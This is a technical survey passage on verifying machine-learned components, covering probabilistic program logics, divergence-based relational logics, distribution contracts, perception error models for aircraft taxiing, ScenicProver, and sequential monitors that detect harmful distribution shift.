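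The last rule lets the prover assign more credit to some results than to others. In one example from the paper, a program draws a whole number from 0 to 3. For 0 and 1 it returns the right answer. For 2 and 3 it draws again and returns a wrong answer half the time. The prover needs credits of 0, 0, ½ and ½, which average ¼, the program's exact failure probability. The union bound logic gives ½, because it either applies the worst branch's failure probability to every draw or excludes the results 2 and 3 and counts their total probability, ½, as failure.

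For a certificate, the function to choose is 1_B, which is 1 on failing inputs and 0 on all others. Nobody knows where it is 1, but its average under P is at most ε. The call then has the triple

{credit(1_B(x))} label = classify(x) {label is correct},

which is valid in every starting state. If x is in B, the prover has credit(1), which proves anything. If x is not in B, the label is correct and she needs no credit. The average matters only at the draw.

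The filter-and-classify program needs a starting credit of c = ε/p, or 0.1. The proof goes like this:

1. Before each draw, the prover has credit(c). She chooses F(x) = 1_B(x) for dark images and F(x) = c for all others.
2. The average of F is at most ε + (1 − p)c = 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1. This equals c, so she can afford it.
3. If x is not dark, she has credit(c) again, and the loop continues from the same condition as before.
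4. If x is dark, she has credit(1_B(x)), which pays for the call.

The label is therefore wrong with probability at most 10%, as in the other derivation, and the loop needs no limit on the number of tries.

This proof does not show that the loop ever ends. Aguirre and colleagues have a second version of Eris that counts endless runs as failures, and they use it to show that such sampling loops end with probability 1. Suppose the prover starts with a credit of one in a million. A dark frame ends the loop and needs no credit, so the sampling rule lets her give all of it to the other frames, and each rejection multiplies her credit by 1/0.99. After 1,375 rejections, her credit exceeds 1 and nothing is left to prove. The same argument works for any starting credit above zero, so the probability that the loop never ends must be zero.

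Credits can also be spent across a whole run in which earlier answers influence later inputs. The fourth section showed that the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the failure rates in error-free runs. To prove this with credits, the prover starts with credit equal to that sum. At each step, the prover holds credit equal to the expected number of failures still to come in the error-free run, given what has happened so far. Each new input changes this expectation, but on average the new value, plus 1 if the input makes the component fail, equals the old one. The prover can therefore spend 1 credit on each failing input as it arrives.

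Suppose 20% of days are foggy, the classifier fails on 0.5% of foggy frames and on no others, and each run makes 100 calls in one day's weather. Credits bound the probability of a failure in a run at 10%. The union bound logic could exclude foggy days, which gives a bound of 20%, or allow 0.5% for each of the 100 calls, which gives 50%, so its best bound is 20%.

Eris has a rule only for drawing whole numbers from 0 to some limit, all equally likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) handle other distributions in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, using a definition they credit to Marionneau and colleagues. Code samples from a distribution if, for every bounded function F, it turns a credit equal to F's average under that distribution into credit(F(x)), where x is the result. They extend the definition to continuous distributions by replacing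 sums with integrals, and verify programs that sample from the uniform, normal and Laplace distributions.

A camera isn't a program the prover can verify, so she must assume that each new frame from `camera.read()` follows P, regardless of what happened before. This assumption is false for neighbouring video frames and for a car whose braking changes what it sees next.

The order of events can be a problem too. Suppose a program draws a secret number from N + 1 possibilities, and unknown code then guesses it without seeing it. The guess is right with probability 1/(N + 1), but in Eris the prover must choose F at the draw, before she knows the guess. The same problem arises if a program reads a frame and unknown code then selects one of several classifiers, each with its own set of failing inputs. Li and colleagues show that a rule for predicting the guess in advance would make Eris unsound.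 Their logic, Elton, treats the secret as a draw that hasn't happened yet, so the prover can wait for the guess before she spends her credits.

### Comparing the program with the test sampler

Instead of a filter, the upstream code may be a second source of images that differs slightly from the one in the tests. Relational logics suit this case because their statements relate two programs, which here are the code that produces the call's input and the sampler that produced the test inputs. A bound on the divergence between their outputs gives a bound on Q(B) through the formulas in the second section.

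*Approximate Span Liftings* (Sato, Barthe and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier logic of this kind, by Barthe and Olmedo, that covers the f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(w), where w is the density ratio and f is a convex function. Setting f(w) to w ln w gives the KL divergence, (w − 1)² gives χ², |w − 1|/2 gives total variation, and max(0, w − M) gives the excess s in the mixed bound M ε + s.

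The key rule is the one for sequences. Suppose the first program runs a₁ and passes its result x to b₁, while the second runs a₂ and passes its result to b₂. Then

D(a₁; b₁ ‖ a₂; b₂) ≤ D(a₁ ‖ a₂) + the largest value of D(b₁(x) ‖ b₂(x)) over all x.

*Divergences on Monads for Relational Program Logics* (Sato and Katsumata, 2022) includes a more general form of this inequality in its definition of a divergence. Its logic then works for any divergence that satisfies the definition. Total variation, KL and Rényi divergences add up as shown. For χ², two steps with values u and v combine to u + v + uv. For the mixed bound, the s values add and the M values multiply.

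For example, suppose the test sampler and the program both pick a time of day and then take a photograph. If their distributions over times differ by a KL divergence of 0.05 nats, and their distributions over photographs differ by at most 0.05 nats for any given time, the total divergence is at most 0.1 nats. By the second section's table, a component with a certified failure rate of 0.1% then fails on at most 3.7% of the program's inputs. The rule uses the largest divergence between the photographs at any time, so if they differ greatly for one minute each night, that minute determines the bound.

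When both programs run the same code in the second step, the last term is zero. The rule then becomes the data processing inequality from the second section: running the same code on two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. In a relational logic this is an ordinary proof step, and the filter-and-classify program needs it once:

1. Compare the loop with a single draw from P. Every set of images is at most 1/p = 100 times as likely after the loop, so M = 100 and s = 0.
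2. Both programs now run the classifier and compare its label with the correct answer. This is the same code, so the same M and s still apply.
3. In the tests, "wrong" has probability at most ε. In the program, its probability is at most 100ε, or 10%.

Some natural measures of shift fail this test, such as the share of inputs under Q whose ratio exceeds M. Sato and Katsumata give a counterexample, which we illustrate with M = 2 and three kinds of images. Under Q, 10% of images show snow and 90% show tunnels. Under P, 45% show tunnels, 55% show open road and none show snow. The ratio exceeds 2 only for snow, so the share is 10%. The same alarm, run on images from both distributions, goes off for 10% of snow images, 90% of tunnel images and no others. It therefore sounds in 82% of cases under Q and 40.5% under P. The ratio for this outcome is slightly above 2, so the share rises from 10% to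 82%. The excess s, by contrast, falls from 10% to 1%.

Relational logics can also help with the stuck pixel from the second section, for which every ratio-based divergence is infinite. Barthe and Olmedo's logic lets the prover specify how the outputs of the two programs must be related, so they need not be equal. The prover can match each test image with its copy in which the stuck pixel is zero. Under this matching, the divergence between the two distributions is zero. If both images in each pair have the same correct label, and a separate proof shows that the classifier gives them the same label as each other, the certificate carries over unchanged.

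Barthe and Olmedo's version handles only discrete distributions and f-divergences, which don't include the Rényi divergence. Sato and colleagues give a logic that covers normal distributions and Rényi divergences. They developed it for differential privacy, where algorithms often add normally distributed noise.

*Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2019) instead puts divergence bounds into a program's types, so that a type checker can track them. This required extending an existing type system, partly because the KL and χ² divergences violate the triangle inequality. For the same reason, a team that has one bound between its test images and a simulator and another between the simulator and the road can't simply add the two. Suppose brightness is normally distributed and shifts by half a standard deviation between the test images and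 the simulator, then by the same amount in the same direction between the simulator and the road. Each shift has a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, but the two together have 0.5, not 0.25. The rule for sequences doesn't apply here, because it combines successive steps of a program rather than bounds along a chain of three distributions.

### Machine-checked proofs

Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, has checked all the results in Eris and Elton. Liu and colleagues also used it to check their results for continuous distributions, except for two standard facts about integrals that they assumed because their library lacked them. These checks show that each logic's rules are sound and that the example proofs follow them. They don't cover the assumption that a camera's frames follow P.

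The examples are mostly randomised algorithms and security protocols. The proofs in Eris cover hash functions and data structures whose memory allocator sometimes fails. A proof in Elton shows that unknown code can hardly ever recover a random secret from its hash. The examples closest to machine learning are programs that learn from data by Bayes' rule, which Barthe and colleagues verified with the type system for differential privacy in the second section. One program uses patients' records to estimate how common a disease is. It learns a distribution with only two parameters, and the proof covers the patients' privacy, not the accuracy of the estimate.

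These examples don't show whether anyone has verified a program with a real neural network in this way. The size of the network would not be an obstacle, though it is for the verifiers in the third section, because the derivations above use only the fact that P(B) is at most ε. They would be the same for a network with a thousand parameters or a billion. The difficult part would be justifying the assumption about the inputs, because a program's text doesn't determine what its camera will record.

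## How do assume-guarantee contracts state which input distributions a component accepts?

In a program logic, the claim that a classifier's input follows P is one line in a proof about the whole program. When different teams build the parts of a system, they need this claim at the boundary between parts so that each team can check its own side. An assume-guarantee contract states the claim there by pairing an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it does whenever the assumption holds. For a search routine, the assumption might be that the list is sorted, and the guarantee that the routine returns the right position.

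A condition on single inputs rarely works for a learned component, because nobody can describe the inputs that it gets right. In a distribution contract, the assumption is therefore a set 𝒜 of input distributions, and the guarantee is a failure bound that holds on all of them:

Q(B) ≤ ε for every Q in 𝒜.

A certificate is a contract whose set of accepted input distributions, 𝒜, contains only P. The guarantee must hold for all the distributions in 𝒜 at once with confidence 1 − δ, because engineers may write the rest of the program after seeing the test results.

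### Checking that two parts fit

The upstream code also needs a contract. Its guarantee is a set of output distributions, and the two parts fit if this whole set lies inside the classifier's assumption. Suppose a filter passes at least 10% of frames. Its contract assumes that the frames follow P and guarantees that the output has a maximum ratio of 10. The classifier's contract assumes a maximum ratio of 10 and guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%, which follows from a certificate of 0.1%. The filter's guarantee matches the classifier's assumption, so the parts fit, and checking this doesn't require running them together.

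If a new version of the filter passes only 5% of frames, its maximum ratio is 20 and the check fails. The team can make the check pass by weakening the classifier's guarantee to a bound of 2%, which the same certificate supports for ratios up to 20. Replacing the classifier is simple if the new one's contract refines the old one, which means it relaxes the assumption and strengthens the guarantee (*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, 2017).

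The chain of checks ends at the camera because no upstream team can guarantee the distribution of its frames. That distribution therefore remains an assumption, which engineers can at best monitor while the system runs.

### What to put in the assumption

The narrowest assumption is that the inputs follow exactly P. Few programs meet it. Self-correction does, because it draws its own inputs uniformly, and so does a program whose testers collected their images at the call site. Any edit to the upstream code may make the assumption false.

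A wider assumption allows every Q whose ratio to P belongs to a given class. If the class contains all ratios up to M, the guarantee is Mε. For prediction sets, a smaller class can avoid the factor M. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) show how in *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*. The user lists some basic functions of the input, such as a constant, the brightness and the car's speed. The method then replaces the single threshold of conformal prediction with one that depends on these functions. It fits the threshold by quantile regression on the calibration scores together with a candidate score for the new input, and keeps a candidate answer if its score is no higher than the threshold. For every weighted sum f of the basic functions that is never negative,

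E[f(x) · (1_miss − ε)] ≤ 0,

where 1_miss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer, and the average covers both the calibration data and a new input from P. If f is the density ratio of Q, the left side is the miss rate under Q minus ε. One calibration therefore gives the same ε for every such Q. The sets grow on inputs that the model finds hard, and a longer list of functions needs more data. Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method doesn't provide a separate δ.

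*Universal Adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar condition. To apply it to failures, a team trains a second model p̂(x) that predicts how likely the component is to fail on x. The team then checks on labelled data from P that the average of w(x) · (1_B − p̂(x)) lies within some α of zero for every ratio w in the class. If it does, then for every Q in the class, Q(B) lies within α of the average of p̂ over inputs from Q. The team can therefore compute a bound on Q(B) for each new program from unlabelled inputs. Like other additive bounds, this one helps with rare failures only if α is very small.

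Another option is to divide the inputs into cells and certify each cell separately. If P_j is the distribution of test inputs in cell j and ε_j the bound there, then any mixture of the cells with shares q_j satisfies

Q(B) ≤ q_1 ε_1 + q_2 ε_2 + ... ≤ the largest ε_j.

Suppose 90% of the frames under P show daylight, 9% dusk and 1% darkness. A team could draw 4,603 frames from P or collect 1,535 in each of the three cells. If every test passes, the frames from P give a bound of 0.1% at 99% confidence. For the cells, the team allots a third of δ to each bound so that all three hold together with 99% confidence, and each bound is then 0.37%. The table shows what the three contracts guarantee for four programs, where "none" means that the call-site distribution lies outside the assumption.

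| Frames at the call site | Exactly P | Ratio at most 10 | Any mixture of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as P | 0.1% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 50% daylight, 40% dusk, 10% dark | none | 1% | 0.37% |
| Only dark frames | none | none | 0.37% |
| Only wet roads in daylight, 10% of P | none | 1% | none |

The cell contract covers a shift to darkness of any size, but not a shift within a cell. Under P, one in nine daylight frames shows a wet road, so a program that selects only those frames has a ratio of 9 within the daylight cell. The team can multiply the cell's bound by 9, which gives 3.3%, or make wet daylight a fourth cell and test there. A filter fits the cell contract if it selects frames based only on their cell, as `is_dark` does when darkness defines the cell. A filter with a stricter brightness limit does not fit, because it favours the darkest frames within the cell. Neither does the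 radar check from the first section, because it changes how common obstacles are there.

Each cell also needs enough tests. In the sample of 4,603 frames from P, about 4,143 would show daylight, 414 dusk and 46 darkness, giving bounds of 0.14%, 1.4% and 11.7%. A bound of 0.1% in all three cells requires 5,701 tests in each, or 17,103 in total. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 cells, and the same bound would then require about 11.8 million tests. The approach of Gibbs and colleagues needs only eleven functions for ten features, but its guarantee then covers only ratios that are weighted sums of these functions. If the functions are indicators of the cells, the guarantee again covers mixtures of the cells.

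### From probabilistic automata to probabilistic contracts

Probabilistic contracts predate the concern with learned components. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), a contract specifies whether certain input variables behave probabilistically or non-deterministically. A probabilistic input has a known distribution, as in the assumption "exactly P". A non-deterministic input may take any value. This is the widest possible assumption, and under it an image classifier that fails on even one image has no useful guarantee.

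An assumption can also bound the probability of a single event. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker describe components as probabilistic automata, which are state machines with random steps and free choices. They write ⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q to mean that in any system where A holds with probability at least p, component M ensures G with probability at least q.

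In their example, a controller detects a fault and shuts a device down. It first tries to send a warning and succeeds 80% of the time. Without a warning, the device fails to shut down properly in 10% of cases. The proof has two parts:

1. The controller alone sends a warning before shutdown with probability at least 80%.
2. If a warning comes first with probability at least 80%, the device avoids failure with probability at least 98%, because 20% × 10% = 2%.

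Neither part of the proof requires a model of the combined system, which may be too large for a computer to analyse. The device's part also applies to other controllers. If a controller sends the warning 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 99.5%.

This works like a cell contract with two cells, "warning" and "no warning", and a limit on the share of inputs in the worse cell. Such a limit helps when one cell has few tests. The 46 dark frames above give a bound of 11.7% for darkness. If the upstream code guarantees that at most 10% of inputs are dark, the overall bound is 10% × 11.7% + 90% × 1.4%, or 2.4%.

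Feng and colleagues also automate the search for the assumption. A learning algorithm generates a candidate, a model checker tests it, and the algorithm uses any counterexamples to improve it. Some true properties have no suitable assumption of this form, so the tool also computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system is safe.

Later frameworks let contracts describe more kinds of system. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* uses Markov chains in which random steps represent a component's uncertain behaviour and other steps represent communication. The 2017 paper on stochastic contracts writes assumptions and guarantees in a temporal logic for stochastic signals. Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* treats behaviours as distributions over whole traces and allows time and states to be continuous. Continuous states matter for sensors,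 because a short list of discrete states cannot represent every reading. The paper includes machine learning among its sources of randomness and applies its proof rules to automatic emergency braking. An earlier paper by Hampus and Nyberg gives a typical requirement, that the probability of an unsafe state within 10,000 hours be below 0.05.

*Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) addresses similar systems. According to Vin and colleagues, both this work and Hampus and Nyberg's theory concentrate on abstract theory and leave open how engineers verify the contracts. Someone still has to measure the probabilities for a learned component.

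### Error rates for each state of an aircraft

A perception contract can connect a network with a controller by listing, for each true state of the vehicle, the estimates that are accurate enough to keep the controller safe. One team can then prove that the controller is safe under the contract while another measures how often the network violates it. Watson and colleagues cite several papers on such contracts, but note that the contracts cannot quantify a system's safety when the network violates them. A bad estimate may lead to an accident or have no effect, depending on where the vehicle is and what the next estimates are.

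Watson and colleagues instead measure how the errors are distributed in each state. TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the third section, estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The researchers divide the distance into five bands and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. For each state, under each of two lighting conditions, they count how often the network outputs each of the 15 states. When the aircraft is in the central band and pointing straight ahead, the network gets both right on 964 bright images and reports a turned heading on 44. On dark images, it gets both right 499 times and reports the same wrong heading 621 times.

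These frequencies define a Markov chain. At each step, the chain draws an estimate from the row for the current state, the controller reacts to it, and the aircraft moves. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The table gives the largest failure probability over 40 steps, for two limits on the starting distribution.

| Lighting | At least 90% start central and straight | At least 90% start within 4.8 m |
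|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| 20 bright steps, then 20 dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| 20 dark steps, then 20 bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Light or dark at random at each step | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row shows the results of using a single error model for all images. When the aircraft starts at the centre, this model gives ten times the true value for a bright day and little more than half the true value for darkness. The order of the conditions also matters, probably because 20 bright steps give the controller time to bring the aircraft back to the centre before dark.

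To combine such results, Watson and colleagues use statements of the form {φ} C {ψ} {ε}. If the distribution over starting states satisfies φ, then the aircraft fails during scenario C with probability at most ε, and the distribution over the states of the surviving runs satisfies ψ. A second statement {φ′} C′ {ψ′} {ε′} can follow if ψ implies φ′. This is the check that two parts fit, applied to distributions over the aircraft's states instead of images. The total failure probability is then at most

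1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

If every scenario on a list leads from φ back to φ with failure probability at most ε, then running any k of them one after another, in any order, fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The paper's example has two states, with failure probabilities of 20% and 10%. Suppose φ requires that neither state has more than 70% of the probability. The worst starting distribution puts 70% in the first state, so the failure probability is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low by its own formula.) The runs that don't fail satisfy φ again, so three repetitions fail with probability at most 43%. Without φ, a proof would have to use 20% each time, which gives a bound of 49%.

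For the aircraft, a suitable φ gives a bound of 30.6% for each scenario of 20 steps, whatever the order of bright and dark. After three scenarios, the bound is 67%. In a second study, a simulated racing car estimates its position from laser readings. The bound per track segment is 13% for tracks made of straights and right turns, and 74% if the track may also include left turns. Watson and colleagues advise caution with these high figures because their models are coarse, but a designer can still use them to see that the left turns need work.

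The error model is a cell contract with 30 cells, 15 for each lighting condition. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that the distribution of the network's estimates within each cell does not change. The model's frequencies also have no confidence bounds. For a hypothetical component with no test failures, bounding the failure probability at 0.1% in all 30 cells with 99% joint confidence would take about 240,000 tests.

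The Markov chain also assumes that, given the current state, the network's error at each step is independent of its earlier errors. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that makes an error because of a shadow in one frame will probably make it again in the next. If the network is wrong on 10% of images in some state, the probability of three wrong estimates in a row is 0.1% with independent draws, but up to 10% if the same image persists. The true failure probability could therefore be well above the computed one, even if every frequency in the model is correct.

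### Prediction sets passed between modules

Prediction sets provide another kind of guarantee to the next part of a program. Ramalingam and colleagues pass these sets through ordinary code. An object detector's prediction set is usually infinite, so they describe it with intervals for an object's coordinates and a finite set of possible categories. The code then computes with these descriptions, a technique called abstract interpretation.

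The output sets can become very large in long programs. When the whole program is available in advance, the method can also calibrate intermediate results and intersect the calibrated sets with the propagated ones. For the program in the first section that counts people near the left edge of an image, propagating the detector's sets gives a count from 1 to 3. Calibrating the program's count directly gives a margin of 1 around the predicted value of 1, so the count lies between 0 and 2. The intersection is 1 to 2. The second calibration makes the sets smaller but applies only to that program, so editing the counting code would invalidate it but not the detector's own calibration.

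The counting program has only one learned module. With a second one, the choice of calibration inputs becomes critical. Suppose a distance model receives crops from the detector's boxes. Calibrating it on correct crops is enough if the program does the following:

1. It computes a set of possible boxes that contains the correct box for at least 95% of images.
2. It runs the distance model on the crop from every box in this set, and gets an interval for each.
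3. It outputs all distances that lie in any of these intervals.

If the correct box is in the set and the interval for the correct crop contains the true distance, then so does the output. If each condition holds with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90% probability by the union bound. The distance model's behaviour on wrong crops can only enlarge the output. This extends the fourth section's argument about error-free runs to sets.

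The argument fails if the program passes on only the detector's best box. The distance model's inputs then depend on the detector, so the team must calibrate the model on that detector's crops and recalibrate it whenever the detector changes. Running the model on every possible crop avoids this dependence, but when there are infinitely many boxes, the program would need a verifier that bounds the network's output over a whole region of images. Such verifiers require a lot of computation for large networks, as discussed in the third section.

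### ScenicProver

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, combines tests, proofs and assumptions in one argument about a whole system. Engineers describe the system's environment in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program draws a starting scene, and a simulator then produces the rest of the run, in which the environment reacts to the system at each step. The program and simulator together define the trace distribution, and all probabilities in the argument refer to that distribution.

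The contracts themselves contain no distributions. A run satisfies a contract if the assumption is false in that run or the guarantee is true. A contract can therefore hold with high probability just because its assumption is rarely true. If 1% of runs are dark, the contract "if it is dark, every label is correct" holds in at least 99% of runs, even if the classifier is always wrong in the dark.

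The tool combines contracts by the union bound. If one contract holds in at least a fraction p₁ of runs with confidence c₁, and another holds in at least a fraction p₂ with confidence c₂, then both hold in at least a fraction p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs with confidence c₁c₂.

Vin and colleagues add a rule called weak merge for contracts that cover different conditions. If A₁ is the first contract's assumption, the tool takes a bound p₁ for runs in which A₁ holds and a bound p₂ for the others. The merged contract guarantees that one of the two guarantees holds whenever one of the assumptions does, and its bound is

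p₁ · Pr(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − Pr(A₁)).

This is the formula for a mixture of two cells. The tool doesn't need to know Pr(A₁) if someone has proved the first contract. It draws scenes at random, counts those that meet A₁ as successes, and simulates only the rest. This saves time only if the tool can check from the starting scene whether A₁ holds.

One of the two case studies is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must keep its distance from the wall and the floor, but move closer to them when it is too far away. The engineers assume that its two position sensors and its motors meet their specifications when satellite reception is good and the wind is light. The proof assistant Lean checks that the drone behaves correctly under these assumptions. About 53% of scenes meet the conditions on reception and wind.

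In eight hours, direct testing of the whole drone completed 1,752 runs without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success, at 99.9% confidence. The combined method drew 3,718 scenes in the same time. It used the proof and the specifications to count 1,980 as successes without simulation, and simulated the other 1,738, again without a failure. This raises the lower bound to 99.81%, so the upper bound on the failure rate falls by about half.

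Wind and reception don't depend on the drone's actions, so the result can also be adjusted for a windier place. If 80% of scenes fell outside the specified conditions, the bound would be 20% × 100% + 80% × 99.60%, or 99.68%, as long as the distribution of scenes within each group stayed the same.

The automatic emergency braking case study is harder to interpret. The engineers assume that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and that the laser is accurate in clear weather. If the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median of the radar, laser and camera readings is too, however wrong the camera is. This reasoning covers about 35% of scenes. After eight hours, the combined method gives 94.59% for the whole braking system at 99.8% confidence, compared with 91.55% for a baseline that Vin and colleagues describe as testing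 the system as a whole.

The assurance case in the paper's appendix shows that the baseline tested only perception. The baseline puts a lower bound of 92.55% on the share of runs with accurate distance estimates, then subtracts 1% for an assumed rate of brake failure. The combined method starts from 95.59% and subtracts the same 1%. A car can keep the required distance from the one ahead even when its estimate is inaccurate, so testing that distance directly might have given a much higher bound than either method. If the car had kept the required distance in all 3,594 of the baseline's usable runs, the bound would have been about 99.8%.

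The two perception results also differ by more than chance can explain, so the drone study is better evidence for the combined method. In the perception study, the baseline found 220 failures in 3,594 usable runs, or 6.1%. The combined method found 197 in 5,519 usable scenes, or 3.6%, counting the scenes covered by the proof as successes. Both percentages estimate the same failure probability, but they are more than five standard errors apart. Perhaps some of the baseline's failures occurred in scenes where the combined method assumes there are none. At a failure rate of 3.6%, the baseline's smaller sample would still have given a bound of about 95.4%, so the larger sample accounts for only 0.2 of the three percentage points by which the combined method improves the bound.

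### Retesting after a change

Vin and colleagues argue that testing by component saves work when engineers change one part of a system, because only that part needs new tests or proofs. This holds for proofs, which cover every possible run, but not always for tests, because the trace distribution depends on the whole system. If a new controller follows other cars more closely, the camera receives different images, and the old test results describe runs that no longer occur in the same proportions.

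In the braking study, the effect would probably be small because the simulated sensors add errors that depend on the weather and the width of the car ahead, and the controller influences neither. The controller could still change how long the car follows another one, which matters because a single bad estimate breaks the contract for the whole run. With a real camera, speed and distance would also affect blur and the size of the car in the image.

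A team can sometimes avoid new simulations by replaying the old ones. It feeds the recorded inputs of each run to the new controller and compares the outputs with the recorded ones. If they match throughout a run, the new system would have produced the same run from the same random seed. The total variation distance between the old and new trace distributions is therefore at most d, the probability that a run contains a difference. An old bound of ε on any component's failure probability per run becomes ε + d. If 4,603 recorded runs show no difference, d is at most 0.1% at 99% confidence, provided that the engineers didn't use these recordings to design the controller. If the new controller's outputs differ from the old ones in every run, d is 1 and the team has to repeat the tests.

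Evidence from outside the simulator raises the same problem. The braking study assumes that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of runs, because separate tests could establish this. But the rule for combining contracts requires the 99% to hold for the simulated traffic. Tests on a dry track would justify the assumption only if the brakes worked equally well on the simulated roads, or if the engineers added a contract for wet roads.

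### Using the same runs for several contracts

The confidence c₁c₂ requires independent evidence, which Vin and colleagues assume. But they point out that each simulated run can provide evidence for every contract in the system. Two bounds from the same runs are generally not independent, since one unusual sample can affect both.

The union bound removes the need to assume independence. If one bound is false with probability at most δ₁ and the other with probability at most δ₂, both are true with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, however they depend on each other. For two bounds at 99.9% confidence, this gives 99.8%, compared with 99.8001% from multiplication. For 20 contracts at 99%, the union bound gives 80% and multiplication gives 82%. The tool could therefore drop the independence assumption with almost no effect on the published results.

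Checking contracts on the same runs can even improve the result. Suppose a team checks two contracts on the same 4,603 runs and finds no violations. If it bounds each contract's violation rate separately and combines the bounds, it can claim with 98% confidence that at most 0.2% of runs violate a contract. If it instead counts the runs that violate at least one contract, it has a single test with no failures and can claim a bound of 0.1% with 99% confidence.

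## Can a running system detect that its inputs have left the certified distribution?

No contract can guarantee what a camera will record, so the system needs a runtime monitor to check whether its inputs still come from the certified distribution. A monitor can address three questions, which need different data.

| Question | What the monitor needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the input distribution changed? | Inputs | Whether the change does any harm |
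| Has the failure rate risen? | Inputs with correct answers | Whether silence reflects safety or too little data |
| Does the guarantee still hold? | Inputs, and assumptions about the correct answers | Whether the assumptions are true |

Whether the inputs have changed and whether the component fails more often are separate questions. When a car moves from a city to its suburbs, the images change a great deal, but the obstacle classifier may work as well as before. A component's failure rate can also double from 0.1% to 0.2% while its inputs look much the same.

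### Testing for a higher failure rate

An ordinary statistical test is valid for one look at a sample of fixed size. Suppose a team runs a new test every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing changes, the team has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes tests that stay valid when a team checks them after every input.

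The simplest test of this kind works like a bet against the certificate. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after every failure, and multiplies it by 0.998/0.999 after every correct answer. If each input has a failure probability of at most 0.1%, regardless of earlier results, the stake cannot grow on average, because 0.1% × 2 + 99.9% × 0.998/0.999 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the system runs, so the team can raise an alarm when it does.

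The condition "whatever happened before" is stricter than the certificate, which limits only an average. If the classifier misreads the same shadow in ten consecutive frames, the stake grows about a thousandfold and sets off an alarm, even if such shadows are rare enough that the average stays within the certificate's limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mostly compare the running system's failure rate with the rate on held-out test data instead of a fixed limit. They compute an upper limit on the failure rate under P and a lower limit, valid at all times simultaneously, on the failure rate in use. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The new distribution may keep drifting, as long as the inputs are independent.

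In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones. Only one of the distortions tested, shifting the digits sideways or up and down, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. Another experiment added fog to small photographs and monitored prediction sets with a permitted miss rate of 10%. Only the densest fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerance of five points. These tolerances are far too coarse for a component certified at 0.1%. With 1,000 held-out examples, sampling error alone added about 2.5 points to the upper limit in the paper's simulations.

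All these tests need correct answers, though the answers may arrive late. A car can check a distance estimate a few seconds later, but most of its labels may never be checked. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case where correct answers are unavailable. Any method that works without them needs a further assumption, because two environments can supply identical inputs and differ only in the correct answers.

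A long period with few failures also delays the alarm. Suppose the classifier fails on 0.05% of its first 100,000 inputs, and the rate then jumps to 1%. The stake has shrunk to about 10^-28 by the time of the jump, so it takes roughly 11,800 more inputs to reach the threshold of 100. The usual remedy is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. If the team accepts one false alarm per 20,000 inputs on average, the delay falls to about 1,700 inputs, but a false alarm is certain eventually.

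### Ignoring harmless shifts

A monitor can also bet using conformal prediction. For each new example, it computes the share p of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score. If the distribution has not changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 (with random tie-breaking). To detect a shift toward higher scores, the monitor can multiply its stake by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if the distribution has not changed. This factor is 1.45 for p = 0.05 and 0.55 for p = 0.95.

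This bet can also grow and raise an alarm when a shift is harmless, for example when patients become younger and their illnesses easier to predict. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids many such alarms by weighting the calibration scores, as in weighted conformal prediction. A second bet uses only the inputs. When this second bet detects a shift, the monitor starts to estimate the density ratio and uses it to correct for the shift. The main bet then grows only if the correction fails. If both bets detect a change, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct. If only the main bet does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

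In a test on medical spending data, a mild covariate shift began after 500 of the 3,000 test examples. Coverage stayed above its 90% target, but the unweighted monitor raised alarms. The weighted monitor raised none, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On artificially brightened photographs, the weighted monitor raised no alarm at mild and medium levels of brightening but did at the strongest.

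They also measured how many examples each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, the weighted monitor needed 116, 190 and 173 examples on average on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537, 603 and 803. This may be partly because every score adds evidence to the monitor's bet, whereas the older test counts only whether a prediction set missed the correct answer. When both methods were allowed one false alarm every 20,000 examples on average, the gap was much smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

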